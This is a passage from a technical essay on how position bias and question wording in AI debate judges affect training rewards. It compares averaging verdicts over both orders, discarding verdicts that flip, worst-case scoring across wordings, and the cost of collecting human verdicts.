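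Calculating log-odds requires probabilities, but a judge usually gives votes. A single vote amounts to a win rate of 0% or 100%, whose log-odds are infinite. The same problem often arises with eight votes. If Alice's true chance of winning in first position is 95%, she gets all eight votes about two-thirds of the time. Adding part of a vote to each side keeps the log-odds finite, but the result depends on how much is added. For eight votes to none, the log-odds are 2.8 after adding half a vote to each side and 2.2 after adding a whole vote.

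With a judge model, researchers can instead read the probabilities the model assigns to the possible first words of its answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that this shortcut exaggerates position bias. Some judge models do not begin with a verdict, and forcing one from the first-word probabilities tends to return whichever response came first. On 924 pairs of this kind, the forced readings flipped 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the models wrote out their answers. The error would cancel from s and only inflate b if the false readings favoured the first side equally in both orders, but this is not guaranteed.

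Log-odds may not make a better reward either. Arnesen and colleagues trained a debater using the log-odds of the judge's confidence as the reward, and it won 42% of the time against one trained on the plain confidence. They did not average over orders, so their result does not settle whether log-odds would work better here. But log-odds give large rewards for making a near-certain win slightly more certain, which may be a poor use of training.

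Another option is to fit s and b together across many comparisons, as *DIAL* does. This works with single votes because the whole dataset provides information about b. If b is the same for every debate, showing some debates in both orders is enough to estimate it and correct the rest.

### When the pull differs between the sides

The model so far gives both sides the same advantage from going first. That may be wrong. Alice might open with a child's asthma attack, which colours everything the judge reads afterwards, while Bob's case about delivery routes works about equally well in either position. Let Alice's pull be bA and Bob's be bB:

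log-odds that Alice wins when first = s + bA

log-odds that Alice wins when second = s − bB

There are now three unknowns and two measurements. If the measured log-odds are again 3 and −1, they fit several different judges equally well. One finds Alice's case stronger (s = 1), and both pulls are 2. Another finds the cases equal (s = 0), with a pull of 3 for Alice and 1 for Bob. A third finds Alice's case weaker (s = −0.5), with pulls of 3.5 and 0.5. All three judges give the same verdicts at the same rates, so the order-averaged target is 0.61 for each.

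More votes cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the explanations predict identical data. Averaging the log-odds doesn't help, because it gives s + (bA − bB)/2, which mixes Alice's strength with her extra benefit from position. Xu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for features of the answer itself, such as length. In 48 sets of real comparisons, the data contained no information about how much of an answer's success came from its quality and how much from the judge's preference for padding, even after a 26-fold increase in the number of comparisons.

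They suggest either checking the correction against a few trusted labels or showing the same content in two versions that differ only in the suspect feature. Value questions have no trusted labels, which rules out the first remedy. The second would require a version of Alice's speech that made the same case but was known to get no advantage from its place in the order. But if an opening shapes how the judge reads the rest, that effect may be part of the case.

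For value questions, the order-averaged target sets the neutral point by convention, halfway between the verdicts from the two orders. A good argument for this convention is that each side goes first equally often. But one side may still gain more than the other from its turn in the better position, so the averaged verdict does not show what the judge would have decided without any order effect.

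### What a 50% average can mean

If a judge model always picks the same position, averaging its verdicts over both orders gives 0.5, the same score as for a model that rates the two options equally. In the *BayesJudge* tests on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent answers on 908 comparisons. It picked whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on one. Averaging would score all 795 as ties, although the model's answers may not have reflected the summaries' merits.

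Other averages have the same ambiguity. In the Gemma runs with a correct belief in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy averaged 62% over the two orders. A judge who was right 62% of the time in each order would have the same average, but their accuracy, unlike Gemma's, would not depend on the order.

During training, a judge who always follows position provides no useful signal but does no harm on average, because Alice earns 0.5 whatever she says. A judge with a strong but finite pull provides a weakened signal. When the cases are nearly equal, a small improvement in Alice's speech raises her averaged reward by only 42% as much with a pull of 2 as with no pull, and by only 7% as much with a pull of 4. If each debate is judged only once in a random order, the reward still varies widely with the order drawn, and this noise makes the small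 signal harder to detect.

Reporting the order gap next to the average removes this ambiguity, because the two numbers together determine p1 and p2. With human judges, another ambiguity remains that averaging over orders does not resolve. If half of a group votes for the car ban in each order, everyone may be torn, or half the group may firmly want the ban while the other half firmly opposes it.

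### The last speaker's advantage and the error of a debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives a reason to look at the order gap even when the average seems satisfactory. It analyses a simplified game called feature debate. The question has a true answer between 0 and 1, such as the share of asthma admissions that a car ban would prevent. Each debater names an answer, then they take turns revealing one true fact at a time. The judge updates correctly on each fact but stops after a fixed number. Each debater then loses points the further their own answer is from the judge's final belief, and gains points the further the opponent's answer is from it.

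The last speaker has an advantage because the opponent cannot respond to the final fact. Suppose, with best play, the judge's belief ends at 0.7 if the debater arguing for a higher value speaks last, and at 0.3 if the other debater does. Kovařík and Carey call the width of this interval δ, which is 0.4 here. This δ is unrelated to the residual above. They prove that when a coin toss decides who speaks first, every answer inside the interval is equally good for a debater. For example, if Alice says 0.6 and Bob says 0.4, whoever speaks second gains 0.2, the distance between their answers.

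The width limits how accurate the debate can be. Since the debaters may settle on any answer in the interval, the worst-case error is the distance from the truth to the farther end. This error is smallest when the truth lies in the middle, where it equals δ/2, or 0.2 in this example. If the truth is 0.9, the error can reach 0.6. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the speaking order makes a large difference to the debaters' scores, the debate is probably far from reliable. They treat the unfairness as a symptom of this unreliability rather than a serious problem in itself, since randomising the order or having both sides speak at once would remove it.

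In their most extreme example, the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of facts hold, and the judge always expects to see no more of them. Each new fact reverses the judge's belief, so the interval runs from 0 to 1 and the last speaker can always win. Averaging the judge's final beliefs over the two orders would give 0.5 regardless of the truth.

A small order gap is much weaker evidence that a debate is reliable. Suppose a claim is true only if eleven facts hold, and each debater can reveal only ten. The debater defending the truth can never finish the proof. In Kovařík and Carey's version of this example, the judge's belief ends at 0 in both orders when the true answer is 1, so the order gap is zero but the error is as large as possible.

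Kovařík and Carey's result concerns speaking order. Their judge updates correctly on every fact, so reordering a finished transcript would not change its belief. A display-order effect like Gemma's therefore points to a fault in the judge, not to a debate that was too short. Kovařík and Carey also note that real debates may favour the first speaker, because early claims can anchor the judge.

The result also depends on there being a true answer. The definition of a debate includes a measure of how far each answer is from the truth, and Kovařík and Carey apply it to value questions too, such as which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial. If there is no true answer about the car ban, "error" has no meaning there, and the gap only measures how far the outcome depends on procedure. A weaker claim requires only a fixed standard, such as the win rate the ban would have among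 fully informed residents. At least one of p1 and p2 must differ from that standard by at least half the order gap, which is 15 percentage points in the car debate. The average could differ from it by more or less than that, since the standard need not lie between p1 and p2.

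## Counting only verdicts that survive a reversal of order

Researchers can count a verdict only if it is the same in both orders, instead of averaging the two verdicts. This swap-consistent target needs a rule for debates where the verdict flips. Researchers can score such a debate as a tie, discard it, or give both debaters zero reward.

For the car ban, p1 is 0.7 and p2 is 0.4. If the two verdicts are independent, the ban wins both with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and loses both with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The other 54% of pairs flip. The debaters' average rewards then depend heavily on the rule for flips:

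| Treatment of a flip | Alice's average reward | Bob's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Half a point each | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Discard the debate (average over the rest) | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Nothing for either side | 0.28 | 0.18 |

### Scoring flips as ties

With half a point for a flip, Alice scores 1 if she wins in both orders, ½ if she wins in one and 0 if she wins in neither. This is the average of her two verdicts, so her expected score is (p1 + p2)/2 whether or not the verdicts are independent. When the judge has to pick a side, counting flips as ties therefore gives the same target as averaging over the two orders. It also has the same weakness, since a strong pull towards one position shrinks the score towards one half. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) uses this kind of half-credit to train an image generator, scoring each comparison between two images as 1, ½ or 0.

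The two rules can give different scores if the judge may also answer "equal". Suppose a judge picks the ban in one order and says "equal" in the other. Averaging gives Alice 0.75, while a rule that requires a win in both orders gives her 0.5. *EigenBench* (2025), a method for measuring how well models' behaviour fits a written set of values, uses the average in this case. It records a tie when a judge prefers opposite answers in the two orders, but leaves a preference paired with a tie unchanged.

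### Discarding flips

If researchers discard the flips, Alice's share of the surviving verdicts is

p1·p2 / [p1·p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)]

Alice's odds among the surviving verdicts are the product of her odds in the two orders, so the log-odds add. In the log-odds model, where s is the strength of Alice's case and b is the pull of going first, the sum is (s + b) + (s − b) = 2s, which cancels the pull but counts the strength twice. With s = 1 and b = 2, Alice wins 88% of surviving verdicts and coverage is 29%. The same judge without any pull would choose her 73% of the time, and the order-averaged target gives her 61%.

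Fitting a preference model to the survivors and halving the resulting log-odds recovers s. Averaging the log-odds also gives s, but this method needs only single votes, so it avoids infinite log-odds for individual debates. It also works if the pull varies from debate to debate. In the example with three traffic policies, the ban is 2 units above the charge among the survivors, the charge is 2 above no change, and the ban is 4 above no change, so one set of scores fits all three comparisons. Without the halving, the scores would be twice as large as they should be, which matters if training weighs them against another term, such as a penalty for long speeches.

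The cancellation fails if one side gains more than the other from going first. The log-odds among the surviving verdicts are then 2s + bA − bB, which mixes strength with position, as averaging does.

A simple identity connects the survivors to the average:

average − ½ = coverage × (share among survivors − ½)

The averaged lead equals the lead among surviving verdicts multiplied by coverage, because verdicts that flip when the order is reversed contribute exactly one half to the average. With s = 1 and b = 2, Alice's lead among survivors is 0.38 and coverage is 0.29, so her averaged lead is 0.11.

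### If the two verdicts are not independent

The doubling is exact only if the two readings are independent, which is doubtful for judge models. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) gave four small judge models 100 comparisons twice in the same order, and no verdict changed. Reversing the order changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. For judges like these, chance enters mainly through which debate they read, and a vivid anecdote that wins a debate in one order is still there in the other. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.17 between the errors of separate, untrained judge models. The errors in two readings by one model are probably more correlated than that.

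At the other extreme, whatever moves the judge away from s could be identical in both orders. With s = 1 and b = 2, coverage is 32% and Alice wins 85% of the survivors, so the log-odds are 1.7 instead of 2. With no pull (b = 0), the two verdicts always agree and the log-odds are 1. The survivors' log-odds can therefore be anywhere from s to 2s, and halving them may overcorrect.

Two classical models of ties correspond to these extremes. In Davidson's 1970 model, the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two sides' strengths. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) shows that this separates whether there is a tie from who wins otherwise, so dropping the ties doesn't distort the result for who wins. Independent verdicts produce flips that follow Davidson's formula exactly, with a strength difference of 2s.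 In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a tie occurs when the difference falls inside a threshold, and the two questions can't be separated in this way. Verdicts with fully shared randomness follow that model, with b as the threshold. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that ties become more likely under both models as the two sides' scores get closer.

With human judges, researchers can make the two verdicts independent by having a different person read each order. But then the two people may disagree for reasons unrelated to order. If half of all residents firmly want the car ban and half firmly oppose it, half of these pairs will disagree even though reversing the order would change nobody's verdict.

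### Discarding flips during debate training

Fitting a preference model to the surviving verdicts produces the doubling, but using the verdicts directly as rewards in reinforcement learning, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, does not. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly subtract a baseline from each reward and make a speech more probable only if its reward is above the baseline. One half is a natural baseline for debate, because the two debaters' rewards add up to one. With that baseline, a tie earns ½ − ½ = 0 and leaves the model unchanged, just as a discarded debate does.

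Counting only surviving verdicts trains in the same direction as the order-averaged target, and only the size of the update differs. If the algorithm averages over surviving debates instead of all debates, 29% coverage makes each update about 3.4 times larger, which a change in the learning rate could also achieve.

This equivalence doesn't hold for other baselines. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, compares several answers to one prompt, gives half a point for ties and subtracts the group's average. Suppose Alice writes four alternative speeches at the same point in a debate. Two win in both orders, and the verdicts on the other two flip. If flips count as ties, the group average is 0.75, so the winning speeches get +0.25 and the others get −0.25, and the model learns to prefer speeches that win in both orders. If flips are discarded, the two remaining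 speeches have identical rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group.

### Giving both sides nothing

Under the third treatment, a debater earns a point only by winning in both orders. The two debaters' rewards sum to one if the verdict is the same in both orders and to zero if it flips, so debate is no longer a constant-sum game.

This gives both debaters an incentive to help the judge ignore order, for instance by restating the opponent's case fairly before replying to it. When their cases are equally strong and the pull is 2, each wins in both orders only 10.5% of the time, compared with 25% without the pull. Scoring flips as ties offers no such incentive, since each side averages one half with or without the pull.

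The drawback is that a losing debater has less reason to look for rebuttals. Suppose Bob wins only 5% of the time in either order, and he finds a rebuttal that raises this to 95% when he goes first but does nothing when he goes second. If flips are ties, his expected reward rises from 0.05 to 0.50. If flips earn nothing, it rises from 0.0025 to 0.0475. The rebuttal may expose a real flaw that this judge notices only in one position, yet training would barely reward it. The case for debate relies on each side benefiting from the other's mistakes, and giving flips no reward removes much of that benefit. The debaters' combined reward is also higher in one-sided debates than in close ones, which is a risk if a training method lets one role benefit from the other's reward.

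Evaluations of judge models often use the same strict scoring. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports "consistent accuracy", which gives a judge credit only if it is right in both orders. This suits grading a judge because guessing by position earns no credit, and the grading doesn't need to give an opponent an incentive.

### Three scores for the same judge

These numbers can be far apart, as they were for the small judge model Gemma. In the correct-belief runs of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Gemma was right in 94.8% of debates when the true side went first and 29.3% when it went second. It was therefore right in both orders in at least 94.8 + 29.3 − 100 = 24.1% of debates and at most 29.3%. This means its verdict changed with the order in 66% to 76% of all debates.

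If c is the percentage of debates that Gemma judged correctly in both orders, then it judged c − 24.1 percent incorrectly in both. Its accuracy on verdicts that survived the reversal is therefore c/(2c − 24.1), which ranges from 85% when c is 29.3 to 100% when c is 24.1.

One could report the same verdicts from this judge as 62% accurate (the average), 85% to 100% accurate (after discarding flips) or 24% to 29% accurate (consistent accuracy). Survivor accuracy is much higher than 62%, but it covers at most about a third of the debates, and discarding the rest has not made Gemma any better at judging them.

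*Euston* (2026), for example, reports both numbers, although its pairs do not come from order swaps. Its model assesses pairs of mathematical statements, one of which is corrupted. After training, the model gave the two statements different verdicts in 41% of pairs and was right in 84.1% of those. Counting each of the other pairs as half right, it scored 64.0%. Before training, it gave different verdicts in 21% of pairs and was right in only 40.5% of those, which is worse than guessing.

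A verdict that survives a swap is better evidence than one that flips, but only moderately good evidence. Shaik and colleagues tested their four judges on 534 pairs of responses with reference answers, and the judges' verdicts flipped on 32% to 50% of the pairs. The judges' first verdict matched the reference on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs and on 47% to 51% of the flipping ones. Discarding flips removed verdicts that were close to chance, but roughly a third or more of the remaining verdicts were still wrong.

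### Which debates survive

Discarding also changes the mix of questions. In the log-odds model, a debate is more likely to survive if the judge finds one side much stronger. These figures assume independent verdicts and a pull of 2:

| Strength of Alice's case (s) | Alice's win rate without any pull | Coverage | Alice's share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 21% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 29% | 88% |
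| 2 | 88% | 50% | 98% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | over 99% |

Suppose half the questions in a training set are evenly balanced and the judge has a firm view (s = 4) on the other half. After discarding verdicts that change when the order is reversed, the balanced questions make up only about 19% of what remains. The set would lose most questions like the car ban and keep questions like whether a student may look up answers during an exam. Carro and colleagues' paraphrase test had already filtered their moral questions in a similar way. Economists face a similar difficulty when they infer a population's preferences from the people who choose consistently.

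The number of questions discarded depends on the judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts failed to match when the order of two answers was reversed, across 1,120 pairs. The rate was 76% for Llama 3 8B, 44% for a small Qwen model and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the judge in Kenton and colleagues' debate training. Switching from Llama to Gemini could therefore triple the surviving data and add questions that Llama's inconsistent verdicts had excluded.

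Some evidence favours strict filtering. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) removed preference pairs whose ranking a separately trained reward model disputed, and models trained on the remaining pairs did better on almost all benchmarks. However, that filter checked whether two models agreed, not whether a verdict survived a reversal of order. The benchmark gains also don't show whether the filter removed most of the contested value questions.

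A more serious worry is that the judge's firm views may be wrong. In some runs of the debates on technology claims, the researchers gave the judge models a false belief. Across several ways of doing this, Gemma picked the true claim in 27.1% of debates when the true side came first and 7.0% when it came second. Qwen did so in 11.7% and 3.6%. By the same arithmetic as before, coverage would be at least 66% for Gemma and 85% for Qwen, but at least 91% of Gemma's surviving verdicts and 96% of Qwen's would be wrong. Both judges would look more dependable than Gemma did with a correct belief, because a strongly prejudiced judge also tends to give the same verdict in either order.

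Filtering by confidence, which researchers can do with human judges, has a similar limit. In the same study, human verdicts were right 61.3% of the time overall. Among the 27.6% of verdicts from people who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. But in the group experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

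Value questions have no reference answer to expose such a prejudice. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) collected questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas and political controversies. Models that often gave balanced answers when asked directly tended to take sides as judges, even though they could declare a tie. How often a judge stayed neutral after a debate depended little on which models had debated, which the researchers read as a sign that judges keep their initial stance. Where human answers were available, the judges with the most consistent stances matched them least. This result follows partly from the choice of questions, since any decisive judge will differ from a divided public, but it does show that consistency is a poor guide to whether a verdict represents what people think.

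### Letting the judge say "equal"

Some flips may occur only because the judge isn't allowed to decline to choose. Zarei, Chang and colleagues tested this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), using summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four models wrote summaries of similar length, and four judge models compared them in both orders. The article came either before or after the summaries, giving eight combinations of judge and layout.

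When judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order changed their verdict on 24% to 53% of pairs. In seven of the eight combinations, judges favoured the summary printed next to the article, so moving the article could reverse the direction of the bias. The verdicts that survived the reversal rarely contradicted one another. Among sets of three pairs in which every pair had a consistent winner, at most 1.7% contained a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a.

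Adding an "equal" option did not help by itself. Total disagreement between the orders, which now counted both reversals and pairs judged "equal" in only one order, rose in six of the eight combinations. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, reversals fell from 27.1% to 12.8% of pairs, but another 26.4% were "equal" in only one order. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the option in only one of 1,200 pairs, yet its reversals in the same layout rose from 53.2% to 69.8% because the changed prompt made it favour the first position more. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses containing advertisements, also counts a tie that appears in only one order as an error. Its eight judges could declare ties, but reversing the order still changed 31% of their verdicts on average.

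Zarei and colleagues got better results by also having the judge write an analysis of each summary, without naming a winner, before comparing them on four separate criteria. Together, the analysis and the "equal" option reduced total disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with judging the same criteria without either. But this was mainly because the judges abstained, saying "equal" in both orders on 51% to 67% of pairs. They picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of pairs, compared with 37% to 73% when they wrote the analysis but had no "equal" option.

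Disagreement remained highest where judges had real differences between the summaries to weigh. Median disagreement was 43% for informativeness, which requires deciding which facts matter most, and 4% for fluency. Weighing cleaner air against longer journeys is more like judging informativeness, so an "equal" option might remove fewer flips from value debates than the overall figures suggest. The judges became more consistent, but the experiment had no human verdicts for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they also became more accurate.

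### Is silence the right output?

One could reply to the selection problem that contested questions should drop out, because a judge whose view of the car ban depends on who speaks first has no settled view to teach, and counting no verdict is the honest result. Irving and Askell similarly recommended inaction or further deliberation for disagreements that persist after reflection.

This is a good reason not to count a flip for either side. It is a weaker reason to remove the debate from training, because a model trained without the car debate doesn't learn to say that the question is open. Residents will still ask it about car bans, and it will generalise from the remaining debates, where the judge had firm opinions. For the model to stay neutral, researchers would have to keep the flips, label them as undecided and train the model to report that.

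Flips are also an unreliable sign that a question is balanced. In the summary experiment, pairs that flipped were barely more similar in meaning than pairs that did not (0.876 against 0.868 on a standard measure). The difference was larger for pairs that judges called "equal" in both orders, which scored 0.893, against 0.865 for pairs where the judge chose a summary both times. This suggests that explicit ties are more informative than flips, though they partly reflect the judge's settings. When the judge GPT-OSS-120b used more reasoning effort, its share of "equal" verdicts on identical pairs dropped from 12.7% to 2.3%.

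People also don't always want neutrality. Radharapu and colleagues give the example of alcohol, which is legal in some countries but not in others, so developers in each may want their model to take a definite position. A city council has to have some policy on cars, and if its adviser makes no recommendation, the existing policy will probably continue.

### Less strict rules

Requiring agreement in every presentation quickly becomes impractical as presentations are added. In the car example with two wordings, the ban's win rates in the four presentations were 70%, 40%, 60% and 30%. If the verdicts are independent, all four agree only 10% of the time. Accepting agreement in at least three raises coverage to 60%. This rule still excludes a judge who always picks the first side, because that judge's verdicts split two against two. But in every three-to-one result, the verdict flipped under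 one of the wordings when the order was reversed, so the rule no longer guarantees that order made no difference.

The same approach works with repeated votes. Take the judge with s = 1 and b = 2, and collect four independent votes in each order:

| Votes a side needs, out of eight | Coverage | Alice's share of debates that count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 92% |
| 6 | 26% | 99% |
| 8 | 0.4% | nearly 100% |

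Requiring five votes out of eight does better on both measures than a single pair of votes, which gave 29% and 88%, though it takes four times as many calls to the judge. The extra votes add nothing if the judge always gives the same verdict for a given order, as Shaik and colleagues' judges did, because the result can then only be 8–0, 4–4 or 0–8.

Another option is to keep doubtful comparisons but give them less weight. *TUR-DPO* (2026), a method for training models on preference pairs, does this with ties and uncertain pairs. Contested questions then stay in the data, but a small enough weight has nearly the same effect as discarding them.

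*Permutation-Consensus Listwise Judging for Robust Factuality Evaluation* (2026) rechecks a verdict when different orders give different results. In a separate pass, the judge first answers the question itself, then compares both responses with its answer. The original verdict changes only if this pass confirms the new winner. This is a useful safeguard for factual questions. On the car ban, though, the judge's own answer would be one more opinion, and checking the debaters against it would favour whichever side the judge already agreed with.

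## Choosing the orders and frames, and what they cost

Both targets depend on a list of presentations. Averaging uses the list to set the weights, and the stricter rule uses it to determine which verdicts must agree. Someone must decide what goes on the list, and each entry may require another verdict.

### Which orders are available

Researchers can swap the order of the two sides' speeches in a simultaneous debate without changing the wording. Khan and colleagues gave each debater a version of the transcript with its own speeches first. The debaters therefore could not tell which side the judge would read first and had no reason to write a speech that worked in only one position.

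A reversal often swaps the answers' labels along with the speeches. A judge model might favour whatever comes first, or it might favour the letter A. (When Khan and colleagues tried an untuned version of GPT-4 as a judge, it always picked A.) If position and label change together, either preference helps Alice once and Bob once, so it cancels in the average. Telling the two preferences apart takes four presentations, one for each combination of label and position.

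With two sides, a debate can be printed in two orders, depending on which side goes first. If the researcher chooses separately in each of three rounds whose speech to print first, there are eight orders. Treating the six speeches as separate items gives 720, but the other 712 all put some speech before one from an earlier round, so replies can come before the points they answer. Using all 720 makes sense only if the arguments stand alone, for instance if Alice and Bob each submit three short points about the car ban and neither replies to the other.

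Nobody would pay for 720 verdicts on one debate. One solution is to draw a few orders at random. Another is a Latin square, a set of orders in which each point appears once in every position. Here is one for six points:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Order 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Order 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Order 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
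| Order 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Order 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Each point also comes directly after every other point exactly once, and the last three orders are the first three read backwards. A simpler square that rotates the list would put point 1 directly before point 2 in five of the six orders, so point 2 would nearly always benefit or suffer from the same neighbour. The first square still doesn't balance sequences of three or more points. Drawing new random orders for every debate balances those too, but only on average over many debates.

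*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* uses only two orders for panels of judges who read each other's comments. The comments appear in seat order in the first round and in reverse order in the second. In a panel of seven, seat 1 goes first and then last, and every seat has an average position of fourth. But seat 4 is in the middle both times, so it never gets any extra influence that comes from going first or last. The researchers also assigned beliefs to seats at random, so that over many debates no belief was tied to a favourable seat.

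Reversing the speaking order of a sequential debate means arguing it again, as Carro and colleagues did, so the arguments change too. A researcher needs several debates with each opener to separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of speaking order, because differences in verdicts among debates with the same opener show how much verdicts vary with the arguments alone. This multiplies the number of debates to generate and judge.

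A planning method from *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* might reduce the variation. Before the debaters write anything, a content plan sets what each speech will argue and which evidence it will use. The researchers used these plans to add rhetorical tricks to one side's speeches, but the same plan could also be used for a debate in which the other side opens. The two debates would not match exactly, since a rebuttal has to answer whatever came before it.

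The simplest solution is to avoid the sequential format, which is harder to reverse. In their 2024 tests, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in judge accuracy between simultaneous and sequential debates. Those questions had right answers, so the result doesn't rule out a difference on value questions, but it gives little reason to choose the sequential format.

### Which frames, and how much each should count

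Averaging over both speaking orders cancels the effect of going first if that effect is the same for both sides. Frames don't have a natural opposite in this way. If the "ban" wording adds f1 to the log-odds of the car-free centre winning, and the "allow" wording adds f2, the average log-odds is s + (f1 + f2)/2, where s is the strength of the case, and f1 and f2 may not cancel.

Judging the same debate under both wordings shows the difference between f1 and f2, but not whether either wording is neutral. Xu and colleagues proposed showing a judge paired versions of the same content to measure its preference for padding. That method would therefore leave the neutral point undetermined.

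There is also no complete list of frames. The council could ask about banning cars, allowing them, reclaiming the streets or restricting drivers' access. Even if each wording gets equal weight, the result depends on how many versions of each someone happened to write. In the earlier example, the ban won 70% and 40% of the time in the two orders under the "ban" wording, and 60% and 30% under the "allow" wording. The table shows how the result changes as the list grows. The near-copies have the same win rates as the original, and under the loaded wording ("Should the city stop poisoning its children?") the ban wins 95% and 85% of the time.

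| Wordings on the list | Ban's average | Ban's worst case | Other side's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ban" and "allow" | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Both, plus two near-copies of "ban" | 52.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Both, plus two near-copies of "allow" | 47.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Both, plus the loaded wording | 63% | 30% | 5% |

Two harmless paraphrases are enough to determine which side leads. Grouping the near-copies and giving each group equal weight brings the second and third rows back to 50%, but the choice of groups is then arbitrary. Suppose another version describes the car-free centre as the existing plan, and the ban averages 62% under it. The ban's overall average is 54% if this version counts as a third group, but just under 52% if it is grouped with the "ban" wording.

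Near-copies may not have the same win rates either. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two judge models two differently worded but equivalent sets of instructions for comparing chatbot answers. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these changes may be noise, because each majority came from only 20 votes, and two sets of 20 votes on an evenly balanced question would produce different winners almost half the time by chance. Also, the study varied the wording of the judge's instructions, not the question under debate.

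Worst-case scoring gives each side its lowest win rate across all presentations. Near-copies don't affect the score, as the table shows, and a side can score well only if it does well under unfavourable wordings. However, a single loaded wording can ruin a side's score, so anyone who can add wordings to the list can lower the opponent's score at will. Like giving both sides nothing for a flip, worst-case scoring also weakens the debaters' incentive to attack each other's mistakes, because the two scores no longer add up to one.

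Estimates of the worst case from a few votes are also biased downward. Suppose a judge is evenly divided under all four presentations, and researchers collect ten votes in each. The true worst case is a 50% win rate, but the lowest of the four observed win rates will average about 34%, because the minimum comes from whichever presentation got the fewest winning votes by chance. More presentations make this bias larger.

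A third option is to let the judge approve the frames. Before the debate, the judge reads the candidate wordings and strikes out any that seem loaded, and the target averages over the rest. Striking out the wording about poisoned children brings the target for the ban back to 50%. This leaves the decision to the person whose values the target is meant to capture. But a judge who already supports the ban may consider "reclaiming the streets" a plain description. The judge can strike out only wordings that somebody has proposed, and the approvals might depend on the order in which the wordings are listed.

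Requiring approval from both supporters and opponents of the ban would deal with the partisan judge, but it might leave very few wordings. Approval also has to be combined with grouping, because a judge has no reason to reject a fair wording just because it nearly copies another. Whatever the rule, researchers should fix the list and the weights before they see any verdicts, because someone who already knew the win rates in the table could have made either side win using only fair wordings.

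### What the verdicts cost

The detective-story study paid each person $4.50 to judge one debate, which was expected to take 15 minutes. Judging 10,000 debates once in each order requires 20,000 verdicts, which at that rate would cost $90,000, before platform fees and bonuses, and take 5,000 hours. The study excluded 31 of its 400 participants, mostly for failing a check on the story or reading too fast. With the same exclusion rate, 20,000 usable verdicts would cost about $97,600.

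Adding frames multiplies the cost. With two orders and three wordings, judging the same debates in all six presentations would cost $270,000. Showing each debate to one person in a randomly chosen presentation costs $45,000 regardless of the number of frames, but gives only one verdict per debate.

Each 15-minute session included a questionnaire, instructions and a practice round. A person who judged several debates would need these only once, so each verdict would take less time on average. In Khan and colleagues' main test, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts this way. But judging several debates in a row can introduce question-order effects.

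The detective study also paid a $0.50 bonus for naming the real culprit, to encourage careful reading. The car ban question has no equivalent answer to reward. Paying judges for agreeing with each other would encourage them to guess the popular answer, so a study on value questions would probably have to rely on flat pay and attention checks.

Judge models are cheaper, and training them to ignore order might reduce the need for reversed copies altogether.

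### What a second order buys

The researchers who ran the first large debate experiments disagreed about whether to judge every debate in both answer orders. Khan and colleagues did so and recommended that others do the same. Kenton and colleagues tested this advice in 2024 and found that judging twice did not significantly improve average accuracy and only slightly reduced variation. Their judge models favoured one answer position, more strongly in debate than in other formats, but the preference was the same size whether they used one order or both. Kenton and colleagues concluded that randomising the answer order was enough.

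The two groups had different single-order baselines. According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used a single order. This makes a judge who favours the first side look more accurate than it is, and adding the other order removes the error. In Kenton and colleagues' single-order runs, the correct answer came first about half the time, so adding the other order could only reduce noise and should leave average accuracy unchanged, whatever the judge's position bias.

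Even that gain was hard to see in their design. For the second order they generated new debates, whereas Khan and colleagues showed the same debates again. New debates bring new arguments, and the variation in those arguments hides some of the benefit of balancing the orders. (Despite their conclusion, most of Kenton and colleagues' experiments did ask each question in both orders.)

Their advice is sound for measuring average accuracy over many questions. A training reward is different, because it applies to a particular speech in a particular debate. Suppose a debate receives n independent votes. Let m be the average of p1 and p2, and let d be half the order gap. If each vote uses a random order, the variance of Alice's average score is

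m(1 − m)/n

If exactly half the votes use each order, it is

(m(1 − m) − d²)/n

Balancing removes d² because the number of votes in each order no longer varies by chance. There is a third possibility, which is to pick one order at random for the debate and use it for every vote. The variance is then

d² + (m(1 − m) − d²)/n

and it never falls below d², however many votes the judge gives.

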